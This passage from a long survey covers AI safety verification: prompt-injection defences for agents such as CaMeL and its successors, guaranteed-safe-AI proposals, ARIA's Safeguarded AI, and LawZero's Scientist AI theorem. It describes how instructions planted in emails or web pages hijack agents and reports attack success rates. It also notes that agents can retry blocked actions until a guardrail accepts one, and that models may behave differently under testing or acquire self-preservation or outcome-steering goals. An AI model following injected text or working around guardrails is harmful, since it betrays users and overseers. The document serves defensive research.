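Inside the certified radius, testers don't need to search for small changes that flip the label, because the theorem covers every such change, including those from attacks not yet invented. With smoothing, a certificate can still be wrong because of the sampling's chosen error rate, such as one wrong certificate in 1,000, or because of mistakes in the code that adds the noise. With a verifier, testers should still run searches like Jia and Rinard's on the hardware and software that the product will use, especially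 for images that only just pass.

Testers have to measure accuracy separately, on labelled images from the place where the classifier will work. They also have to test changes that move an image far beyond the certified radius, such as fog, glare, rotation or a dirty lens. For a camera on a car, these changes are probably more common than an attack that adjusts pixel values by one step.

### Hostile instructions in an agent's data

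An agent that reads its user's email also reads messages from strangers. If one of those messages contains instructions and the agent follows them, it may leak a document or send money to a thief. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into forms, and programmers solved it by fixing the structure of a query before adding the user's text. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of words.

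Training and filters reduce the risk but do not remove it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of twelve such defences, most of which had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Once attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper also quotes tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with a single attempt and 63% with a hundred attempts.

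### How CaMeL confines an agent

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the consequences if hostile text fools a model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. The planner is a language model that receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values such as a name or a date, but it has no tools. The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the planner's program and calls the tools.

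Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a team's chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three. The planner writes three steps: read the channel, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, and send the message. A hostile post in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the planner never reads it and the quarantined model can't change the program. The design therefore supports this claim:

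If the user's request is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly, text in the data cannot make the agent take a step that the planner did not write.

The post could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against that tool's policy, a short piece of code. A policy might allow a message only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

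The CaMeL paper acknowledges that the system had not been formally verified. Its security claim therefore rests on the system's design rather than a proof, and depends on the interpreter, labels and policies being correct.

CaMeL was tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) lists 16 tasks in banking, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in office work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. The same language model without protection completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text AI companies charge for. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote an earlier, lower result of 67%.

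### What CaMeL leaves open

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies, and the interpreter enforces them even if they are bad. The labels can also be wrong from the start. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL treats it as the user's own words. Strict policies lead to many approval requests, and people who see too many tend to click "yes" without reading them.

Secrets can also leak through side channels, as they do from cryptographic chips. Private data may affect whether a program stops with an error, how often it repeats a step and how long it takes, even if no labelled value goes to the wrong reader. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself and discusses a third, based on timing. Tallam and Miller suggest a machine-checked proof that secret data cannot influence public output except through approved routes.

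Finally, CaMeL controls an agent's actions, so it does not stop attacks that work through text alone. If a document contains a false claim and the agent repeats it in a summary, the user may act on it. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this harm from its goals.

### Tasks that need a change of plan

The seven percentage points that CaMeL lost on AgentDojo depend heavily on the choice of tasks. An agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks completely in advance. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require such changes. In each task, the agent also meets a helpful third-party instruction, such as a shop's page that asks customers to log in before paying. The table gives results under attack, with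 every defence applied to OpenAI's GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 56% | 31% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 1% | 2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained to ignore instructions in data | 53% | 9% |
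| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules that it can update | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and allows checked changes to it | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security there doesn't show that it can complete tasks safely. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* proposes dividing the rate of successful attacks by the rate of completed tasks, but this ratio is undefined for CaMeL because both rates are zero.

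Li and colleagues designed every task to need replanning, so their result is as unrepresentative as AgentDojo's, but in the opposite direction. The drop in task completion for a real user lies somewhere between the two and depends on the work. A fixed plan suits paying a known bill but not debugging a program. The attack figures are less informative than the completion figures, since Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

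Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans. But if a revision depends on what the agent has read, hostile text can again influence the plan. They would let a language model judge the proposed change, provided that it sees only a short structured description and never the raw text. A person would still decide some cases, such as whether to install a software package that a web page recommends, because no general rule can settle whether the user would want it.

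### Successors to CaMeL

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planner that never sees the screen can direct agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes branches in advance for everything likely to appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

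Its guarantee is weaker than the original's. A misleading image on a web page can't add a step to the program, but it can make the model misread the screen, so that the program follows a branch meant for another situation. Policies are little help because a click can close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on its position. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and against a second model, but they call any such defence probabilistic.

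Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks plans before they run. It turns each plan into a finite set of states, and a model checker examines every possible path through them. Rules can therefore cover a whole task, for example that the agent must not cut a computer off from the network without approval, or must eventually close every ticket it opens. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the path and tries again. The method treats a loop as though it could stop after any number of rounds, so it rejects some safe plans. A language model can translate the rules from English, but the resulting specification may be wrong, as it may be in software.

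Independent attacks on these designs are still scarce. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. But the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%, and the adapted attack may just have been less persuasive to the agent. The company behind the test also builds defences of this type. CaMeL is hard to test on other benchmarks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one of its two benchmarks because CaMeL's interpreter and policies would have needed replacing.

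### Testing a confined agent

The planner in an agent like CaMeL never reads untrusted text, so a red team doesn't need to try thousands of wordings to find one that makes it add a step. Testers should focus instead on the policies and the interpreter, which they can fuzz like any other program. Each policy needs examples it must refuse and examples it must allow. Testers can also replace the quarantined model with a program that returns the worst possible values and see what the policies let through. This test is harsher than any particular hostile email, and it doesn't depend on how easily an attacker can manipulate the current model.

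The planner needs its own tests because it can misinterpret an honest request even when there is no attacker. Buyers should measure how many tasks the system completes on their own work, including jobs that go wrong halfway. They should also measure how people respond to approval requests, for instance by occasionally inserting a harmless one that the user ought to refuse.

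## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending guarantees from an AI's outputs to their consequences. CaMeL can stop an agent from emailing the wrong person, but it doesn't predict what the intended recipient will do with the email. A certificate for an image classifier likewise covers the label but not its consequences. For systems that might become more capable than people, the paper called for safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

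"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model describes what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier takes the AI system, or one of its outputs, and produces evidence that the specification holds in the world model, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and it should be conservative where possible.

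### How an output gets approved

The AI proposes something, such as a plan or a piece of software, and the system uses it only if the verifier approves. Nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at the proposal. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple compares the AI to uranium, a dangerous material that does useful work inside a containment vessel.

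He also explains that a world model need not be a simulator. It can't forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but it might support a proof that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the model can allow a range of movements, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for all of them.

As an invented example, suppose an AI controls a vaccine refrigerator that must stay within 3 degrees of 5 °C. In the world model, the AI's control reduces any deviation to at most 80% of its size each minute, and everything else, such as an opened door, adds at most 0.6 degrees. If the deviation is 3 degrees now, a minute later it is at most

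> 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 = 3 degrees.

Smaller deviations also stay within the limit, so a refrigerator that starts in range never leaves it. If a propped-open door adds a full degree every minute, the limit of 0.6 no longer holds and the temperature can climb towards 10 °C.

For a more complicated system, finding a quantity that stays within bounds like this may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann proposes using AI to do the searching and a small, trusted program to do the checking.

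### Weak and strong versions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives examples, with their levels in brackets.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws (4) |
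| Specification (0–7) | The intuitions of human judges (1) | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc tests (1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

At the top level for world models, a system has none, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

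Levels 1 to 5 for the verifier all consist of testing, including fuzzing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or someone might have planted a hidden trigger that testers could not realistically find. The paper still recommends a portfolio that includes ordinary evaluations and red-teaming, because nobody knows which stronger methods will be ready in time.

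Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in their 2023 paper, "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They wanted proofs to extend down to the physics of sensors and chips, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. Ordinary verified code would replace neural networks in the finished product or its key parts. Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which argues that its approach is necessary but accepts that there may be other routes to a guarantee. One would be to extract a readable decision procedure from a neural network and prove that procedure safe without a separate world model.

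### Screening a DNA order

One of the 2024 paper's examples is screening DNA orders. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus. The specification is to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison, and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. For each sequence, the AI has to show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

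"Harmful use" is not yet a mathematical property, so defenders of the approach have suggested a narrower one, that a virus with this sequence cannot enter a human cell. The verifier would pair each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model how they interact in a tiny patch of membrane. The resulting guarantee might be:

> If the list of surface proteins is complete, the model never underestimates a virus's ability to use them, and the machine makes the sequence it was given, then a virus with this sequence cannot enter a human cell.

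Each condition requires measurements. Biologists have to find out which proteins are on which cells, and these vary between tissues and people. They also have to measure how proteins interact and compare the results with the model's predictions. Someone has to sequence samples of the machine's output to check that they match the orders.

The interactions are probably the hardest part. As a rough illustration, suppose the virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, or 30,000 pairs. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly judging any given pair safe, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 3%. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require an error rate of about one in 30 billion per pair. No laboratory could confirm that rate by testing pairs, so the model would need a large safety margin derived from chemistry and physics. It would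 then reject many harmless sequences, and defenders accept that these would include some useful gene therapies.

The guarantee also covers only one route to harm. A virus could destroy wheat without entering a human cell, and somebody could insert a harmful gene directly with gene-editing tools. By 2026 Dalrymple preferred an easier target. He told The Cognitive Revolution that engineers could verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks, instead of proving that a genetic sequence isn't a virus.

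### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics think that world models of the threats people worry about most are far out of reach. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified cell. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to do its damage. Society is even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, the model would have to include anyone who might read it, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context.

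Defenders reply that a model can be sound without being precise. The refrigerator's model only puts an upper bound on how much warming an open door can cause, and doesn't predict when anyone will open it. This works well if the system can still do something useful within a cautious bound. The 727-metre following distance in the argument over Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an example of a bound too cautious to be useful. Critics have asked what a cautious model of human psychology would even look like, and the defenders themselves say their approach doesn't suit chatbots.

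Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can be dangerous by reliably carrying out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weak because a dangerous AI has to predict only one route to success, while a safety model has to cover every route to harm. The AI's own model could also be accurate but impossible for anyone to audit. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model lets outsiders see and dispute them.

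They give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% for ε = 0.000001 but only 37% for ε = 0.001. ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world, because the proof doesn't provide it.

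AI has already made one part of the proposal, writing long proofs, much easier. The 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that writing them will soon stop being the main obstacle. But the world model depends on facts that a proof assistant cannot measure, such as how proteins bind or how often people prop doors open.

### Harm is hard to specify

Even perfect predictions would not determine what counts as harm. Whether a chatbot has followed a rule never to give harmful advice depends on many facts about the people who follow the advice. If the rule covers only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, checking it requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases.

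Designers can use a measurable substitute for the outcome they want, but a capable AI may exploit the difference between the two. For instance, a hospital system told to minimise recorded complications could make complications harder to record. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be very accurate to withstand this kind of exploitation.

They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when the behaviour of its parts is hard to define. For example, engineers cannot say exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but they can define a collision. They also point out, correctly, that most other approaches to AI safety have to formalise a goal somewhere, but this does not solve the problem.

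Defenders argue that narrow uses would be enough even if broader guarantees are out of reach. They say power grids, supply chains and security software have clearer rules than conversation does, and securing them would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. Dalrymple estimates that tasks generating 5 to 12% of GDP could have specifications with only one correct answer. A specification for a mask, for example, could set limits on cost, weight and efficiency, then use perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, to choose among the designs that qualify. The AI would have to prove that no other design was as good. It could still decline to answer, but it would have no freedom to vary the design to hide a message in it.

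That would still be a lot of useful work. But it protects the public from dangerous AI only if nobody runs equally capable systems without these restrictions, which is a political condition that no verifier can establish.

### A limit from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) claims a more fundamental limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million.

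Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system that can express such statements and whose proofs a program can list, and for every sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

> P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could then go through all proofs until it found one of such a statement for a given n, and print the x it mentions. The program needs to contain only the search procedure and n, which takes roughly log n bits. So x would have a description much shorter than n, even though the system had proved that no such description exists.

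The obstacle comes entirely from the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that a string's complexity is above a certain threshold, so it also cannot prove that a string is both that complex and safe. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity does not follow from this. If the policy is that a robot must move at less than 2 metres a second, a program can check any case by comparing two numbers, without proving anything about complexity, even if the input also contains a million random bits.

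Some policies have unprovable cases. For example, no sound verifier can prove, for every program that runs forever, that it runs forever. This limit comes from the property being checked, not the complexity of the programs. A verifier that rejects everything it can't prove is still safe, though it also rejects some good outputs. Hasan's own recommendation, to attach a proof to each output, is compatible with the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues.

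### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show frontier AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

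The programme originally planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he dropped the plan because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools for modelling and verification. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

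Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple considers a general agreement to slow down no longer viable and expects some rogue AI. He hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use the new tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against it.

This approach has produced few results yet. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a pharmaceutical supply-chain project whose team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with companies, but the page reports no safety measurements. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the world-modelling work was still theoretical and that useful tools were due by the end of 2027.

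Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because software is easier to model than biology and there is already some evidence that the approach works. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US defence research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems such as a manned helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call had one track for building verified components and another for attacking them.

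### World models that learn from data

ARIA wants models that people can read and audit. Many robots and game-playing systems already use a different kind of world model, a neural network trained to predict the effects of their actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these networks and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a network is safe.

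Small errors can accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead. A network trained to predict rewards may also discard facts that matter only for safety, and one that generates realistic video may still get the physics wrong. Planning makes these problems worse because a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model rates 990 of 1,000 routes correctly but wrongly rates the other ten as safe and faster than all the rest. The model is 99% accurate, but a planner that picks the fastest safe route will choose one of those ten every time.

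Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model's training data did not include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the system continually estimate the model's error in each area, and that the verifier not certify routes with too little data. The proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested, and Delgrange says that current error estimates often assume that the data will not change.

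Another proposal, which also appears in Yoshua Bengio's plans for a "Scientist AI", is to keep several theories that fit the data instead of trusting one. Dalrymple would write the basic assumptions as readable scientific equations and use neural networks only for calculations whose error a proof can bound. Checking how closely a proposed solution satisfies an equation is often easy, but in a chaotic system a solution can nearly satisfy the equation at every moment and still end up far from the true outcome, so the proof must also bound the error in the outcome.

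### Testing a world model

The most convincing test of a world model is to predict the results of new experiments before running them, as EBR-II's staff did before each loss-of-flow test. The experiments should resemble the situations in which the AI will rely on the model. For a planner, this means testing the plans it ranks highest, under safe conditions, because the model's worst errors are likely to affect those plans.

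If the model gives limits, testers should look for cases that exceed them. The average error matters much less. The refrigerator's doors and surroundings might add only 0.1 degrees in a typical minute, but one minute in which they add 0.9 disproves the limit of 0.6.

Testers also have to search for things the model leaves out. They can check whether the model can represent each accident in past records. For example, a refrigerator model with no variable for a power cut would fail this check without anyone running an experiment. A second model, built separately, allows a form of differential testing, in which a program searches for plans that are safe according to one model and dangerous according to the other. The two models need different data as well as different builders. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data can give a system and its evaluator the same faults.

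Finally, the system needs monitoring in use, because the guarantee holds only as long as the model is right, and a monitor can check that. Suppose the refrigerator is 1 degree too warm. The model allows a deviation of at most 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 degrees a minute later, but the thermometer shows a deviation of 1.7 degrees. The vaccines are fine at 6.7 °C, but the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. A backup controller, such as an ordinary thermostat, can take over before the temperature reaches 8 °C. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such backups because switching off the AI can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or hand over control.

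Monitoring helps most when signs of trouble appear well before the harm. Trouble with a refrigerator shows up a few minutes before it causes harm, but if a DNA company ships a dangerous sequence by mistake, the first sign may be an outbreak.

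## AI designs meant to have no dangerous goals

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach is supposed to work even if the AI has dangerous goals, because a verifier checks everything it produces. Other researchers want to build an AI without such goals. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is designing an AI that only makes predictions and has no preference about their effects. Stuart Russell and his colleagues have studied machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but are unsure what those preferences are, and so have a reason to accept being switched off. Nobody can confirm that a goal is absent by inspecting a trained network, so both groups support their designs with theorems.

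### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. Today's language models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that both steps can produce goals that no designer specified. A model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitation, and rewards can teach it to steer people instead of informing them.

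Scientist AI would learn from relabelled text. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements enter the training data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. A record that a certain website published "the Earth is flat" in 2025 can be true even though the Earth is not flat. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical internet flooded with flat-Earth claims. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claims, while a model trained on relabelled text would mostly learn about the people who make them.

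The central component is the Predictor, a neural network Q that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a broad set of starting probabilities on all the data. Suppose that 30% of rumours about factory closures are true and that a newspaper judges them correctly 85% of the time. If the newspaper reports that a factory will close, the posterior is

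> 0.3 × 0.85 / (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 71%.

If ten websites then copy the report without checking it, the posterior stays at 71%, although an ordinary language model would receive the same claim eleven times. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large body of text, so the Predictor approximates it. A component called the Explainer helps by proposing statements that might explain the evidence, such as "the newspaper copied a press release". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and people can inspect them.

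The training process must not use the effects of the Predictor's answers, a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the reason with the example of a Brazil footballer who has to predict a World Cup result. He could make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Rewarding the Predictor for forecasts that came true after their release could teach it to do the same. The rule also forbids developers from saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts did best in use.

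The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. If publishing a 5% forecast leads to a 5% chance of failure, and publishing a 90% forecast leads to a 90% chance, both forecasts are correct. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, would choose between the two forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to questions like "what would happen if you answered 5%?" is an open problem.

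Finally, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without that answer. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. A rise from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, more than a rise from 50% to 60%, which increases them by 0.41.

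### The theorem

Training produces many imperfect predictors on the way to the posterior, and the theorem bounds the chance that any given step produces a dangerous one. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the AI escaping human oversight, and a limit on how much its log-odds may increase. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds by more than this limit, compared with giving no answers.

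Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. They define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks whose weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band, at any step.

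The theorem is that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. For the proof, let D be the set of dangerous predictors, B a band, ν₀ the distribution of predictors before training and ν_t the distribution after t steps. Then

> ν_t(D) = Σ ν_t(D | B) · ν_t(B)
>
> ≤ Σ C_bad · ν₀(D | B) · ν_t(B)
>
> ≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ ν_t(B) = C_bad · R_shell,

where each sum runs over all the bands. The first line splits the chance of danger by band. The second applies the definition of C_bad and the third that of R_shell, and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

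These steps do not depend on how neural networks learn. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once its main premise, that a finite C_bad exists, is granted. A finite C_bad may still be too large to give a useful limit. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, which any probability satisfies. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance as extremely small under stated conditions, and calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The safety claim therefore depends on evidence that R_shell and C_bad are both small.

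### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 dangerous replies per user, all of which the guardrail wrongly accepts. That makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one of them, the fraction that make them all is

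> 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, since R_shell is by definition the actual fraction. But the tiny number depends entirely on that assumption, which is doubtful for a neural network because it makes all 10,000 judgments with the same weights. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 in some band has learned to treat all affectionate language as harmless, and the chatbot's dangerous replies are all affectionate. Those predictors make every error at once, so R_shell is at least 0.001 however many users there are.

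The paper's appendix describes this weakness geometrically. Its argument for rarity can fail if the dangerous errors lie along directions in which a network can vary a lot without changing its loss. To make such errors raise the loss more, Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of training questions to be about safety. Whether this would expose a flaw like the one about affectionate language depends on which questions the designers include.

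R_shell is also hard to determine. It depends on the properties of the random-weight networks that fall into the low-loss bands where a finished product would be. A network with random weights is almost always a useless predictor, so practically none fall into those bands, and nobody could collect enough of them by drawing networks at random.

Some harms can result from a single error. In LawZero's toxin example, one wrong estimate by the guardrail would be enough to release the recipe. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many or very large errors, so for recipes like this the guardrail's ordinary accuracy matters more than the theorem.

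### Does training favour them?

The main reason to think that C_bad is small is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers. Such training does not directly favor predictors that steer the world, so dangerous predictors could become concentrated only through an accidental link between danger and something that training does reward. This seems a good argument against the football problem, but the paper does not prove that such links are weak.

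The formal version of the rule requires training to treat predictors the same way when equally likely futures are swapped. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. In their example of the rule's limits, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecasts affect which way it goes. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it can steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

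An older discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, covers how a system trained to predict could accidentally come to pursue goals. One side holds that the model that best predicts the data will probably pursue goals, because systems that do are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A critic replies that the argument is about a finished agent locked in a box, whereas developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from it.

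A trained network could still contain a planner, even though the critic is right about the training signal. For instance, predicting a chess champion's moves probably requires something like a search for good moves. That search is harmless if the network uses it only to model the champion. C_bad depends partly on how often training produces a network that also uses search to choose its own answers, and nobody has measured that.

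Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would either appear in the Explainer's statements or have to distort many safety judgments, which would increase the loss. They accept that some of a network's internal beliefs might never be expressed in words. To look for accidental links, they propose testing whether gradients, or other quantities available during training, predict which networks are dangerous among those with the same loss. If they do, C_bad may be large.

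A simpler result in the paper's appendix avoids this premise because it doesn't require a small C_bad. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. However, the result guarantees no protection at any particular point before the limit.

### Is the posterior itself safe?

Both results require the exact posterior to be safe behind the guardrail, a condition that could fail even if each released answer is nearly harmless. Suppose the chance of the harmful event starts at one in a million and each of 1,000 answers raises its log-odds by 0.01. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise from −13.8 to −3.8, and the chance of harm reaches about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say designers must check or assume this condition for each deployment, and suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment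 among its answers.

The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's estimates, not by what would actually happen. If two drugs interact fatally but nothing in the data suggests it, a predictor that encourages doctors to combine them can count as safe. This is a reasonable limit for a theorem about honesty, because no system can warn of a danger that nothing in its evidence suggests. But patients could still die from the interaction, so somebody has to test the Predictor's forecasts against events that were not in its data.

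### Uses outside the theorem

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, agents built around the Predictor, hostile queries, or groups of Predictors that interact. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said the guarantee is about an AI doing something bad "of its own accord". He thought a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was probably even more likely than a loss of control.

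The exclusions affect LawZero's own plans. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI's first job will be to watch other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. An agent whose action is blocked can try again with a slightly different one. If the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each version, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 versions.

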